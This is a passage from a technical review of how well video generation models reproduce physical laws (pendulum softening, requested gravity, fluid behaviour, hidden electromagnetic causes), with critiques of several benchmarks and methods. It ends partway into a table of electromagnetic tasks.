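Tier 1 is linear resonance. At small angles, sin θ is nearly θ and cos θ is nearly 1, so the lamp responds to each shaking frequency separately. Let Ω be the shaking frequency divided by the lamp's natural frequency. Without damping, a point at distance L below the pivot moves 1/(1 − Ω²) times as far as the ceiling. It moves 1.33 times as far at half the natural frequency, many times as far near the natural frequency, and a third as far, in the opposite direction, at twice the natural frequency. All six models reproduced this pattern, with errors of 0.1% to 6%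 in the response at resonance.

Tier 2 tests whether the lamp follows an arc. A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so it has to rise at both ends of each swing. If it hangs one metre below the pivot and swings 20 centimetres to the side, it rises by 1 − √(1 − 0.2²) = 0.020 metres, about one pixel. No input specifies this rise, since the ceiling moves only sideways. Five models kept the lamp close to its circle. SANA failed, with a deviation of 0.64 for swings between 10° and 30°, on a scale where a lamp that never rises scores 1.

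Tier 3 is softening, the lengthening of the period with amplitude. Because sin θ is smaller than θ, gravity pulls a widely swinging lamp back less strongly than the simplified law predicts, so a wide swing takes longer. For a release angle θ₀ in radians and a small-swing period T₀,

T(θ₀) = T₀ · (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

At 60°, θ₀ is 1.047 and the bracket is 1 + 0.0685 + 0.0043 + …, or about 1.073. At 10° it is 1.002, so the period at 60° is 1.07 times as long. For a one-metre pendulum, a full swing takes 2.15 seconds at 60° and 2.01 seconds at 10°, a difference of about three and a half frames.

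| Tier | What the motion must show | Share of the swing's squared displacement in training | Models that reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Linear resonance | The right response at each shaking frequency | nearly all | 6 of 6 |
| 2. Arc | A rise at both ends of each swing | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| 3. Softening | A longer period for wider swings | 0.74% | 5 of 6 with two seconds of history, 1 of 6 from a single frame |

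The 0.74% figure understates the signal for softening. It is a share of the squared displacement, and corresponds to about 8.6% of the displacement itself. Most of it also comes from the 1% of training windows in which the lamp swings beyond 45°, where the effect is large. It is still surprising that five models learned softening from a loss averaged over all the clips.

To test softening, the team released the lamp at angles from 10° to 60° under a motionless ceiling and measured the period. They then calculated the share of the true lengthening that a model reproduced:

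η = (R_generated − 1) / (R_true − 1)

R is the lamp's period at the release angle divided by its period at 10°. At 60° the true value of R is 1.071, so a generated lamp with R = 1.05 has η = 0.70. If the period doesn't change with amplitude, η = 0.

Given two seconds of a true swing as history, the five successful models had median values of η between 0.60 and 1.32. At 60°, that range would mean the period lengthens by 4% to 9%, which is the right direction and roughly the right amount. But two seconds is about one full swing, so the models could have copied its period. To check this, the team replaced the history with one that ended in the same frame but came from an imaginary pendulum whose period does not depend on amplitude. Copying would have removed the softening, but η fell by only 0.02 to 0.20.

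### A missing law or a wrong state?

When the models received one frame instead of two seconds of video, only Wan still reproduced the softening, and it did so in three of four sampling seeds (a seed fixes the random noise from which a clip starts). The other models shrank the swing, kept the period constant, shortened the period, or produced no swing. HunyuanVideo and Helios left the lamp motionless in mid-air in all 40 releases from 60°.

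After two seconds of motion that end in the same pose, HunyuanVideo swings the lamp at once, and the period lengthens with amplitude. It has therefore learned how gravity moves the lamp, although those clips suggest otherwise. The model had only one frame to start from in those clips, and one frame doesn't show the lamp's velocity. Every training clip also began with the lamp at rest and hanging straight down, so none showed it at rest at 60°. From 10° and 20°, close to the starting pose in training, all six models swung the lamp in at least 78 of 80 releases.

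On a general image-to-video benchmark, adaptation made most of HunyuanVideo's moving videos still, so its frozen lamp may partly reflect a broader tendency to freeze single pictures.

The distinction also applies to the free-fall tests, which usually start from a single frame. If a ball hovers, the model may have failed to infer that nothing is holding it up. But a wrong starting state is a poor explanation for the two-ball clips, because both balls fell, but at different accelerations.

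The models also have to carry the state from one window to the next. Replacing a model's own output with true frames at the start of each window removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error after the first two seconds. Using copies of the last true frame instead, which keeps the pose but removes the motion, increased errors about tenfold. The models evidently get the lamp's velocity from the movement in their history.

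### Which length sets the period?

The law for a pendulum also depends on its length, which the models could get from the picture or from the two numbers. The picture and the numbers always agreed in training, so Li and colleagues tested cases where they disagreed. Switching one object from the short to the long numeric lengths should have changed its natural period by 17%, but the period implied by the motion Wan generated changed by a median of 0.31%. In another test, every case received the number 1.134 metres, while the true lengths ranged from 0.70 to 1.76 metres. The lengths implied by the motion still tracked the true ones, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 across the six models.

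The result was the same with two or three objects of different lengths under one ceiling. Each object swung at its own period, whereas a model that relied on the numeric input would have made them all swing alike, because that input contains only one set of lengths. All of these tests changed a visible cause, and the motion changed by approximately the right amount.

Wan also extrapolated somewhat beyond its training lengths. At 0.70 and 1.76 metres, its implied lengths always lay outside the training range on the correct side, with a median error of at most 6.3%. The nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away, so Wan was not showing the case-based imitation that Kang and colleagues found with simulated balls, although their tests went much further outside the training range.

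To find out what pretraining contributed, the team trained two baselines from scratch on the same clips, a simple predictor and a small version of Wan. On validation cases, their errors were about half those of the adapted Wan, and with two seconds of history both reproduced the softening. So the lamp clips alone were enough to teach the law. But from a single frame at 45° or 60°, neither baseline kept the object's shape, and their implied lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 fits, compared with all 36 for Wan. When shown three objects, both baselines merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp was in every training clip. Pretraining seems to have helped the models more with applying the law to unfamiliar pictures than with learning it.

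### The impact that went missing

The team also trained one Wan model on three systems at once: the lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on a shaking floor. The block lifted off at about the right time, and its rocking slowed with amplitude, an effect 72% as strong as the true one. A real block also loses some angular speed each time it hits the floor, but in the generated clips this loss was at most 31% of the true one. True clips that passed through the VAE kept the full loss, so compression did not cause the shortfall. Neither more sampling steps nor true frames as history raised the generated loss to half the true one.

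Softening acts throughout every swing, while an impact lasts only an instant. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why the models learned softening but not impacts. The poor collision scores of unadapted models fit that idea, although those models had other problems too.

The experiments are narrow. The clips are small, most show one object on a black background, and the model receives the complete motion of the ceiling, far more information than a caption gives. Wan kept the right timing under six new earthquakes when given a real photograph of a lamp, but that is only one photograph. Moving the support 750 millimetres off centre made four of the six models drift back towards the middle. The test for softening is also lenient, because a model passes if its period is closer to the true one than to that of a simplified pendulum. Above all, none of the six models could do the task before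 adaptation. The study shows that a model can learn a law of motion through flow matching when the conditions nearly determine the future, but it provides little evidence about which laws a generator has already learned from internet video.

### Asking for a particular gravity

Khanbayov and Kurban tested generators as they come. *PhysWeep* requests a specific value of a physical parameter and measures which value the clip contains. It covers six parameters in five simple simulated scenes, including gravity for a thrown ball, the bounciness of a ball and the friction of a slope. Three open models, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, received a first frame and a prompt that stated the value. Software then tracked the object and fitted the law to its path. If p is the requested value and p̂ the measured one, the recovery error is

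PRE = average of |p̂ − p| / |p|

The extrapolation gap is the PRE for values that are rare in ordinary video minus the PRE for common ones. For gravity, the common values ranged from 5 to 15 m/s², and the rare ones were 1.6, 3, 20 and 25.

The measurement works on clips from the simulator itself, where the recovery error was 0.003 and the measured value rose by 1.0001 for each unit increase in the requested value. On the generated clips of thrown balls, that slope was −0.015 for LTX-Video, 0.070 for CogVideoX and −0.025 for DynamiCrafter, so the requested gravity had no detectable effect. LTX-Video mostly left the ball near its starting point, even when prompted for Jupiter's gravity and violent acceleration.

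The extrapolation gap is hard to interpret for models like these. A model that always produced 9.8 m/s² would have a recovery error of 0.38 on the common values and 2.13 on the rare ones, mainly because dividing by a requested gravity of 1.6 m/s² inflates the error. Its gap would be 1.75, even though its output never changed with the requested gravity. CogVideoX's gap of 1.07 is therefore weak evidence that it reproduces familiar gravity more accurately.

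The study also tested two popular explanations of such failures. A model might fall back on a fixed default, such as Earth's gravity:

p̂ = α·p + (1 − α)·p₀

Here p₀ is the default and α is the weight given to the requested value. Alternatively, the model might use the nearest value in the familiar range. Khanbayov and Kurban fitted both rules to the eight combinations of model and parameter that had enough usable clips, then tested how well each rule predicted clips left out of the fit. Both rules failed this test in all eight combinations.

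In five of the eight, the sampling seed determined the value. With one seed, CogVideoX produced an acceleration of about 11.4 m/s² for every common value requested, with a spread of 0.03. With another, it produced about 7.1 m/s². The average over seeds hides this because it doesn't describe any individual clip.

The procedure would reject a fixed default even if a model returned the same value for every request apart from small measurement errors, because no rule based on the request could predict those errors. The real evidence against a single default is that results differ between seeds. For the bouncing ball, however, the output still looks much like a single default, since every usable CogVideoX clip had a bounciness between 0.97 and 1.00, regardless of the prompt.

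The seed may influence the motion because captions in the training data rarely state an acceleration. The number in the prompt would then rule out almost nothing, and the noise would select one of many possible falls. In that case, the models would be failing to use the parameter in the text, but would not necessarily lack the physical law. One experiment weakens this explanation, because when DynamiCrafter also received a middle frame in which the ball's height depended on gravity, its clips showed almost no acceleration. But the three models are old, the scenes are bare discs on plain backgrounds, and for ten of the 18 combinations no clip was clean enough to measure.

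Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysResponse*, ran a similar test on ten newer models, using scenes of everyday objects sliding, toppling and colliding. To measure gravity in a clip, they simulated the scene with many candidate values and chose the one whose motion best matched. Within scenes, the rank correlation between requested and measured gravity ranged from −0.13 to +0.16 across the ten models, compared with +0.77 for true videos. MiniMax H3 had the smallest gravity error, but in one clip prompted for the Moon's gravity, its objects moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s². So the weakness that *PhysWeep* found also appears in newer models and in scenes with everyday objects.

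*PhysResponse* also includes 51 pairs of videos on either side of a tipping point. In one pair, a slow book leaves a can standing on the table and a faster book tips it onto a shelf. A model that chose each ending at random would get both right in about 25% of pairs, and a model that always produced the same ending would get no pairs right. When the prompts did not describe the ending, the ten models scored between 0% and 12%, which suggests they mostly produced the same ending twice. When the prompts did describe it, the best model, Wan 2.2 14B, reached 42.1%.

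A correct outcome is also poor evidence of correct dynamics. Of 2,385 gravity measurements paired with a check on events, 929 had a correct event but a large error in gravity, while only 48 had an incorrect event without a large error in gravity.

### Changing one detail in the prompt

Most users describe a change in words, not numbers. *What-If World* (Cai, Song et al., 2026) tests such changes with 319 pairs of prompts that differ in one physical detail, such as gentle or hard braking. Both prompts in a pair start from the same frame of a real driving or robot-arm recording, and neither reveals the outcome. A vision-language model judged whether the two generated clips differed as physics predicts. It agreed with people on 82.3% of decisions, almost as often as people agreed with each other.

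Grok Imagine had the best paired score of the nine models, at 51.7%, followed by Veo 3.1 at 50.9%. The four open models averaged about 28%. Scores were much higher on single clips than on pairs. For example, HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64.4% of single clips but only 12.2% of pairs.

Cai and colleagues conclude that models produce individually convincing clips that fail to respond to the change, but this seems to describe only some of the failures. Of the 314 cases in which both clips passed every single-clip check, only 13.1% failed the paired physics check. Most failed pairs must therefore also have contained a visible fault, such as an action that never happened or an unstable background.

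How often the models responded correctly depended heavily on what changed. Averaged over the models, the final outcome changed correctly in 40.4% of pairs that varied a force or its degree, 14.2% of those that varied friction and 7.4% of those that varied an object's mass. A light cup and a heavy one look the same in the first frame. Wan's output likewise followed the lamp's length in the picture rather than the number, although the two had never conflicted in its training clips.

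Simulated scenes allow a stricter test. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) simulates 50 chain reactions, then deletes, moves or resizes one object, or changes its mass. Nine unadapted models generated clips of the original and altered scenes. For all four kinds of change, few of the movements that should have appeared or disappeared did so. Some pairs of clips were nearly identical, and others differed in the wrong way. The models also changed motion that should have stayed the same.

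In an audit of 90 clips from these scenes, 84.4% first went wrong because objects did not stay consistent or an expected event never occurred. The other 15.6% first failed at later links in the chain. A failed intervention therefore may not mean that the model lacks a physical law, since a scene that has already broken down has no proper state for a law to act on.

Some changes, such as a new camera angle or a repainted object, should not affect the motion. *CRONOS* (2026) separates these from changes that may alter the event, such as a different kind of object. Video editing models must instead change the course of events in an existing clip. In *PhyCoVE* (2026), the best of seven editing models reproduced only about one seventh of the physical change that an edit should cause.

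### Playing the video backwards

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sensitivity to cause and effect without generating any clips. It reversed 1,232 real videos and ran the denoising comparison from *LikePhys* on the forward and reversed versions. The Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) is the share of videos in which the reversed version has the larger error, and guessing gives 50%. Reversal changes the whole sequence rather than one cause, so it is not an intervention in the strict sense.

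A model could recognise reversed footage just from the usual direction of movement, such as cars driving forwards. A VLM therefore sorted the videos into those with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, and those without. The Causality Cognition Index (CCI) is the RSI of the first group minus that of the second. A model that is sensitive to causes should have a positive CCI, because reversing the first group also puts effects before their causes.

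| | RSI | CCI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video 2B | 58.9% | −0.2 |
| LTX-Video 13B | 56.5% | −4.3 |
| Wan 2.2 14B | 54.2% | 5.5 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 53.2% | 5.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 49.9% | 5.1 |
| People | 79.1% | 8.7 |

The two LTX-Video models were the best of the 13 at telling forward from reversed footage, but they did no better when the footage showed a cause and its effect. Xie and colleagues conclude that a model can detect the direction of time without understanding causes. Their reasoning is sound, but the differences are small. If the two groups of videos are about equal in size, chance alone would typically move a model's CCI by about three points.

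The RSI itself also gives strange results. On 500 clips of everyday events, the other eleven models denoised the reversed version more accurately more than 60% of the time, which is too often to be chance. HunyuanVideo's RSI was 25.8% on these clips and 86.5% on clips of human actions. The denoising error must therefore depend on something besides the order of events. Until researchers identify it, an overall RSI close to 50% could result from two strong, opposite biases that cancel out.

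## Do generated fluids obey fluid dynamics?

Two numbers describe the state of a swinging lamp, but the state of a stirred glass of water includes the velocity at every point in the glass, and a video shows very little of that velocity field. This makes it harder to tell whether a generated fluid follows the right dynamics or only looks like a fluid.

### The equations and what a camera sees

The incompressible Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids whose density hardly changes, such as water or slow-moving air. Jia, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Implicit Physics Model for Image-based Fluid Simulation*, use them to animate still photographs of natural fluids such as streams and waterfalls:

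∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f/ρ

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at a given point and time, p the pressure, ρ the density, ν the viscosity divided by the density, and f an outside force such as gravity. The long equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with the parcel's acceleration on the left side. The term ∂u/∂t is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and (u·∇)u is the change due to the parcel moving to where the flow is faster or slower. This second term accounts for water speeding up as it enters a narrow stretch of pipe, even if the flow at each fixed point stays the same. On the right, −∇p pushes fluid from high to low pressure, and ν∇²u evens out the speeds of neighbouring layers. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it. At a solid wall, the velocity perpendicular to the wall must be zero.

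A camera records the surface of a liquid, or the dye and smoke that a fluid carries along, but not the velocity u or the pressure p. The recorded images reveal only part of the motion. A ring of dye that rotates about its own centre looks the same in every frame, and evenly coloured water in a full pipe looks still however fast it flows. Pressure is visible only through its effect on the motion.

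Jia and colleagues trained their network with a penalty for breaking the Navier–Stokes equations, but the penalty enforces only part of them. It leaves out the viscosity term, and it also leaves out the pressure term because the training videos provide no true pressures to learn from. The remaining equation is ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = f. In the full equations, pressure turns a stream aside before it hits a rock and keeps ∇·u at zero. Without the pressure term, the network has to learn this turning from real footage and from a separate penalty on water that leaves the river. Its animations still matched real clips better than those of earlier methods.

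### Why a convincing splash is weak evidence

A stream of water two centimetres wide that moves at half a metre per second has a Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, of about 10,000. Flows like this are usually turbulent, so tiny differences grow quickly and the same jug poured twice makes two different splashes. Because a single opening frame has a vast number of physically correct continuations, a splash that looks plausible to a viewer is only weak evidence that the video obeys fluid dynamics.

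Comparing individual pixels or velocities with a reference doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true velocity varies as sin x, and a generated flow has eddies of the right size and strength but half a wavelength out of place. Its mean squared error is 2, while a blurred flow with no eddies has an error of only 0.5. *SIMR-NO* (2026), a method for sharpening coarse simulations of turbulence, therefore also uses the energy spectrum E(k), which gives the kinetic energy at each wavenumber k (small k means large eddies). The displaced eddies match the true spectrum exactly, while the blurred flow has no energy at any wavenumber. A correct spectrum is necessary but not sufficient, because random noise with the same spectrum would pass without moving as the equations require.

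Useful tests for fluids therefore measure quantities that should be the same in every correct clip, such as the total volume, the statistics of the eddies, or the level at which a liquid comes to rest.

The benchmark Physics-IQ does not measure these directly, since it compares moving pixels with a filmed reference. Fifteen of its 66 experiments involve fluids. Motamed and colleagues considered no category solved but found some successes among the fluids. VideoPoet plausibly showed paint being smeared on glass, and Runway Gen 3 plausibly showed red liquid being poured over a rubber duck. The models generally did much better on where motion happened than on when or how much. In a pour, the first frame largely determines where motion happens, because the liquid has to fall from the jug and run down the duck. The score does not measure how much liquid comes out or how fast.

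Two takes of a splash presumably overlap less than two takes of an orderly event, so the revised formula from Rädsch and colleagues should be fairer to fluids than the original.

### Levels, spheres and droplets

The Last Exam by Gao and colleagues has eight tasks on liquids and flow. In each task, a physical law determines something that software can measure in the clip.

| Task | What should happen | Average score | Range across models |
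|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | The liquid settles at the same level in both arms | 96 | 93–99 |
| Floating ice | 91.7% of the ice column is under water | 76 | 67–86 |
| Sinking spheres | Speed grows with the square of the radius | 62 | 50–70 |
| Capillary tubes | The liquid rises higher in the narrower tube | 51 | 11–100 |
| Merging droplets | The total volume stays the same | 34 | 0–62 |
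| Joined soap bubbles | The film between them has a curvature that the two radii fix | 32 | 15–55 |
| Liquid surface | It is perpendicular to the path of a falling ball | 30 | 0–73 |
| Draining funnels | Water slows as its level drops, sand does not | 16 | 7–38 |

The scoring of the vessels task is very lenient, so the models' high scores do not show that they have solved it. A clip in which the levels stay a fifth of the frame height apart would get 92.9 in total, almost the same as the lowest-scoring model (93.09). One of the benchmark's ice-melting tasks also measures water levels but is 20 times as strict, and by that standard the same clip would get 66.

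As with the hanging chain, success here could also come from memorized pictures, since textbook drawings of a U-shaped tube show equal levels. The benchmark checks only the end of the clip, but how the liquid gets there would be more informative. In a tube of even width holding a 40-centimetre column of liquid, a disturbed level should swing back and forth with a period of about 0.9 seconds before it settles.

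Three of the melting tasks are a better check on memory because their correct final water levels differ. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, so when it melts in fresh water the level stays the same. If a stone is frozen into the ice, the level falls, because the stone displaces its weight in water while the ice holds it up but only its volume once it sinks. If fresh ice melts in salt water, the level rises slightly, because the meltwater is less dense than the salt water the ice displaced. Seedance 2.5 scored 95.61, 15.00 and 46.87 on these tasks, in that order. A model that melts the ice but never changes the level would score close to 100 on the first, 15 on the second and up to 57.5 on the third. Seedance's one excellent result may therefore come from leaving the level unchanged by default. No other model scored above 15 on the first task, often because the video did not clearly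 show the required event.

The liquid-surface task shows the direction of gravity with a steel ball that falls beside the vessel. It is much stricter than the vessels task, because an error of 5° halves the angle score. But half of the physics score depends on how straight the surface is and how steadily the ball accelerates, and the clips averaged only 50 out of 100 for visual consistency. A low total may therefore reflect errors in the ball's fall rather than in the liquid. An accelerating vessel would be a cleaner test. In a tank that accelerates horizontally at 2 m/s², the surface should tilt by arctan(2/9.81), or about 11.5°, whereas a model that only reproduced the appearance of still water would keep the surface flat.

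The sphere task has the opposite problem. A small sphere sinking slowly through glycerin reaches a steady speed proportional to the square of its radius (Stokes' law), so a sphere 1.5 times as wide should sink 2.25 times as fast. A clip in which both sink at the same speed would still score 69.6, and the best model scored 69.85. The models' average score of 62 is therefore no evidence that they have learned this relation.

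Droplets are a more revealing test, because conserving area on screen gives a different result from conserving volume. When two equal droplets of radius r merge, the new droplet should have a radius of 1.26r. If it instead covers the same area on screen as the two did together, its radius is 1.41r and it contains 41% too much water. A perfectly round droplet of that size would score about 66, higher than any model scored. VBVR-Wan2.2, a variant of Wan, had the best physics score, but about half of its clips failed the check for visual consistency.

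MiniMax H3 and VBVR-Wan2.2 scored a perfect 100 on capillary tubes. The test checks only whether the liquid stands higher in the narrow tube, not whether halving the radius doubles the height. The scene, too, is a familiar textbook picture.

### Water and sand in a funnel

The discharge task avoids some of these weaknesses because it concerns how a process unfolds rather than how it ends. In this task, water and dry sand drain side by side from identical cone-shaped funnels.

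Water leaves the outlet at a speed of v = √(2gh), where h is the depth of water above it (Torricelli's law). The speed is 1.98 m/s at a depth of 20 centimetres and 0.99 m/s at 5 centimetres, so the outflow halves each time the depth falls to a quarter of its value. The outflow of sand depends on the width of the opening and hardly at all on the height of the sand, because the grains press against the walls and each other, and arches near the outlet carry most of the weight above.

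Gao and colleagues fit the outflow Q in each funnel to Q ∝ h^β. The exponent β should be 0.5 for water and 0 for sand, and the two errors add up:

e = |β_water − 0.5| + |β_sand|

The physics score is 100/(1 + e). If both materials drained like water, the total score would be 71.7. If both surfaces sank at a constant speed, it would be 33.9, because the volume in a cone grows as h³, so a steadily falling surface means Q ∝ h². Seedance 2.5 scored 38.39 and no other model scored above 21.89. Most clips seem to have contained either no measurable discharge or one that resembled neither law.

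The cone makes the task hard to judge, though. Halfway through the draining time, water in a cone should be at 76% of its starting depth and sand at 79%. In a straight-sided container they would be at 25% and 50%, so a clip with a slightly blurred surface would be much easier to judge.

### Predicting colour and velocity together

Since a video doesn't show velocity, one remedy is to give the generator velocity during training. *Physics-Grounded Fluid Video Generation with a Simulation Dataset and Dual-Stream Optical-Flow Supervision* (2026) does this by training a model on 1,638 simulated videos of pouring and sloshing to predict each pixel's motion along with the picture. The paper argues that models trained only to reproduce pixels learn shortcuts that produce plausible texture and colour.

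In *FluidGen*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to three-dimensional velocity. They start from the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 image-to-video model and focus on smoke, fire and explosions. They argue that errors in appearance dominate the loss, so training can easily leave small errors in the motion uncorrected.

The method first converts velocity into an image, with one colour channel storing the speed at each pixel and the other two storing the direction as a pair of angles. The existing VAE can then compress the velocity video like any other clip. However, one of the angles wraps around, so two almost identical directions can have values near 0 and near 1. If the VAE blurs these values together, the result is close to the opposite direction.

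The model then learns to denoise the two latents together. Zheng and colleagues stack the 16 channels of the video latent with the 16 of the velocity latent and widen the network's input and output layers to fit. The new weights start at zero, so at first the model generates video exactly as before. Training uses the ordinary flow-matching loss on about 35,000 clips. Houdini, a visual-effects program with a fluid solver, produced 13,125 of them, which include the true velocities. The remaining 22,000 or so are real footage, which trains the model on appearance but isn't used in the velocity loss.

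The last stage is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of its own outputs. For each prompt and image, the model generates four clips, and a reward function ranks them by their predicted velocities. Training then lowers the denoising error on the best clip relative to that on the worst, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. This stage runs for 500 steps and updates only a LoRA.

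The reward combines thirteen scores, and eleven of them come from the velocity field. Some check that the flow has varied directions and detail at several scales, and others that it resembles the Houdini simulations in its overall activity. Four relate to fluid physics:

- The velocity field should carry itself along from one frame to the next.
- The balance between rotation and stretching should vary from place to place.
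- The flow should contain plenty of vorticity, meaning local rotation.
- The mean squared difference in velocity between two points r pixels apart should grow as r^(2/3), as Kolmogorov's theory predicts for turbulence.

The self-carrying check is the closest to the Navier–Stokes equations, but it amounts to setting their whole right side to zero, which ignores pressure and the buoyancy that makes hot smoke rise. None of the eleven scores tests whether ∇·u has the right value. The rotation scores go up with more swirling whatever the scene, although smoke from a candle in still air begins as a smooth thread. The reward therefore favours turbulent-looking flows, which is usually right for an explosion.

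### Letting a simulator move the water

*Fluid-Gen-Zero* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) takes the motion from a physics engine without changing the generator's weights. Software reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from the input image, and a vision-language model helps interpret the prompt. The simulator Genesis then computes how the object and the fluid move, using guessed values for properties such as viscosity. A planner cuts the 401-frame simulation into shorter clips and avoids cutting in the middle of a splash.

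The simulated motion guides the frozen model during generation, as optical flow or point paths. Sampling starts from a partly noised reference video instead of pure noise. In the early steps, the method overwrites the object's region with this reference and blends the reference more weakly into the fluid's region.

On 43 scenes, Huang and colleagues measured how far the apparent motion in the fluid region departed from the simulated motion. The error fell from 3.95 to 0.84 with the video model Tora, from 5.18 to 0.83 with WanMove, and from 6.45 to 2.07 with VACE. The clips therefore followed the simulator more closely, but the simulator may have been wrong about the scene, since it had to guess depth and material from one picture.

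In the reference video, a cut-out of the object moves across a still version of the first frame, so the fluid does not move. If the simulated fluid moves only slightly in most places, some of the improvement could come from calmer water. The flow error of a motionless fluid would show whether it does, but the comparison includes no flow error for PhysGen3D, which leaves the surrounding fluid almost still.

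Huang and colleagues rated nine methods, including PhysGen3D, with VideoPhy-2, an automatic judge of physical common sense. All nine scored between 4.12 and 4.81 on its five-point scale, and PhysGen3D scored 4.79. MotionCraft scored highest, at 4.81, even though it had by far the largest flow error (10.66) and its images visibly drifted. Simulator guidance cut WanMove's flow error by 84% but raised its score only from 4.21 to 4.30.

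Huang and colleagues suggest that the judge favours smooth, cautious motion because it rates physics separately from whether the clip follows the prompt. This explanation seems right, and it is consistent with the frozen clips in earlier benchmarks. For fluids, such a general score is close to useless for choosing between methods. People were somewhat better at telling the methods apart. Thirteen participants preferred the simulator-guided version in 74% of comparisons for Tora and 69% for VACE, but only 55% (43 of 78) for WanMove, which could easily be chance.

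### What FluidGen's scores measure

Zheng and colleagues conclude that FluidGen substantially improves physical fidelity, but all their metrics measure visual similarity. On 15 recorded sequences of real fluids, they compared each generated clip with the recording using PSNR (a pixel-error score in decibels), SSIM, and two measures of perceptual similarity, LPIPS for frames and FVD for whole videos.

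| Model | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 14B | 22.50 | 0.802 | 569.7 |
| FluidGen before preference training | 31.52 | 0.920 | 192.1 |
| FluidGen | 31.08 | 0.916 | 199.2 |

The 9-decibel gain over Wan is large, cutting the squared pixel error to about one eighth. But Wan's clips also drifted in colour, and fixing the colour alone would raise PSNR. The test sequences come from the same dataset as 15,570 of the training clips, so some of the gain may come from the model having learned how these recordings look. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same clips without the velocity stream, so it can't show that predicting velocity caused the gain. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the training data.

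The physics reward made all three scores in the table slightly worse, although LPIPS improved marginally. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a small loss of fidelity in exchange for better perceptual quality. On 20 other images, the score for image quality, which also measures appearance, rose from 0.428 to 0.463.

The paper reports neither velocity error nor an energy spectrum. The Houdini clips come with true velocities, so a held-out set of them would provide a direct test of the generated velocities. The r^(2/3) rule in the reward is closely related to the energy spectrum, but matching it is poor evidence that the dynamics are right, because the training optimises for it.

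Divergence would be difficult to check even in principle, because ∇·u includes a derivative along the line of sight, which can't be computed from the single velocity per pixel that FluidGen predicts. Divergence also shouldn't be zero in fire and explosions, because hot gas expands. The Houdini simulations of fire and smoke deliberately include this expansion.

As further support, Zheng and colleagues fed generated velocity fields into Houdini to drive a fluid simulation, and call the fields "physically accurate". But a fluid solver normally corrects the velocities it receives by computing the pressure that restores the required divergence at every step, so even a flawed field would produce a smooth, believable plume.

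## Can a model learn electromagnetic causes that the camera cannot see?

Dye and smoke make part of a fluid's velocity visible, but ordinary footage has no equivalent for an electric charge, a current or a magnetic field. A charged ball looks like a neutral one, a live wire looks like a dead one, and a magnet can look like any other piece of metal. Two scenes can therefore match in every pixel at one moment and then develop differently.

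Suppose two light balls hang on strings from the same point, and somebody holds them together and then lets go. If the balls are neutral, they stay where they are. If both carry the same kind of charge, they push each other apart. Coulomb's law gives the force:

F = k·q₁q₂/r²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between them, and k is about 9 × 10⁹ in standard units. If each ball weighs 1 gram, hangs on a 30-centimetre string and carries 0.1 microcoulombs, the strings settle at about 17° from the vertical. Doubling the charge on each ball increases the angle to about 27°. The frame in which the balls are released looks the same in all three cases.

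A second frame resolved a similar ambiguity for the hanging lamp by showing its velocity. A few extra frames would also help here, but only after the balls have started to move. If the force depends on a current that is switched on later, earlier footage does not help. An ideal flow-matching model given only the first frame would again produce each outcome at its training frequency. Balls that stay together are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks Coulomb's law, unless the prompt says that they are charged.

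A text prompt can state the hidden quantity. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) uses prompts that include such numbers, and a language model writes a program that draws each scene. One prompt describes a particle with a mass of 1.5 grams and a charge of 1.5 microcoulombs, and another describes a metal ring rotating in a magnetic field of 0.05 tesla. But even a stated cause may have no visible effect. If the particle crossed a field of that strength at 1 metre per second, its path would curve with a radius of mv/(qB), which is 20 kilometres, so it would look straight. A useful test therefore needs a scene in which the hidden cause has a visible effect.

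### Why one benchmark left electromagnetism out

In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) test 13 laws from solid mechanics, fluids and optics, but none from electromagnetism. One reason is that they kept only short prompts about everyday scenes without specialised laboratory equipment, and no electromagnetic prompt met those criteria. Their main reason, though, is that most electromagnetic effects look just like effects with other causes, so a vision-language model can't verify the mechanism from the clip. Their example is magnetic repulsion, which they say looks identical to the rebound after a collision.

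This is a good argument about a single clip. If one magnet slides towards another and turns back a millimetre short of it, a blurry clip won't show whether they touched. But no clip shows gravity either, and free-fall tests measure only how objects respond to it. Electromagnetism can be tested the same way. If somebody flips one of the magnets, the repulsion becomes attraction, whereas colliding objects would rebound in either orientation.

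The most useful pairs tie the hidden cause to a detail that the camera can see. They rely on induction. When the magnetic flux Φ through a loop changes (for a uniform field at right angles to the loop, Φ is the field strength times the area), a voltage appears around the loop:

ε = −dΦ/dt

In a closed metal ring, this voltage drives a current. The minus sign means that the current opposes the change that produced it, which is Lenz's law. If a coil under the ring suddenly switches on, the induced current makes the ring jump away from the coil. If the ring has a slit, the voltage is still there, but current cannot flow all the way around, so the ring stays down.

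The same reasoning applies to metal plates that swing through a magnetic field. Loops of current in the metal, known as eddy currents, quickly brake a solid plate. Slots interrupt the loops, so a slotted plate swings for longer. If the two plates have the same mass and moment of inertia, ordinary mechanics cannot explain the difference.

A correct clip of this kind shows that the motion depends on the right detail, which is the behavioural standard this comparison can test. It doesn't prove that the network represents a current, since the network may have learned the outcome from footage of a classroom demonstration.

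### Six tasks and eight models

Gao and colleagues include six electromagnetic tasks in the Last Exam, with four clips per model for each task. Most of the tasks compare two objects in the same clip.

| Model | Charged balls | Magnetic braking | Coil and lamp | Jumping rings | Swinging plates | Compasses |
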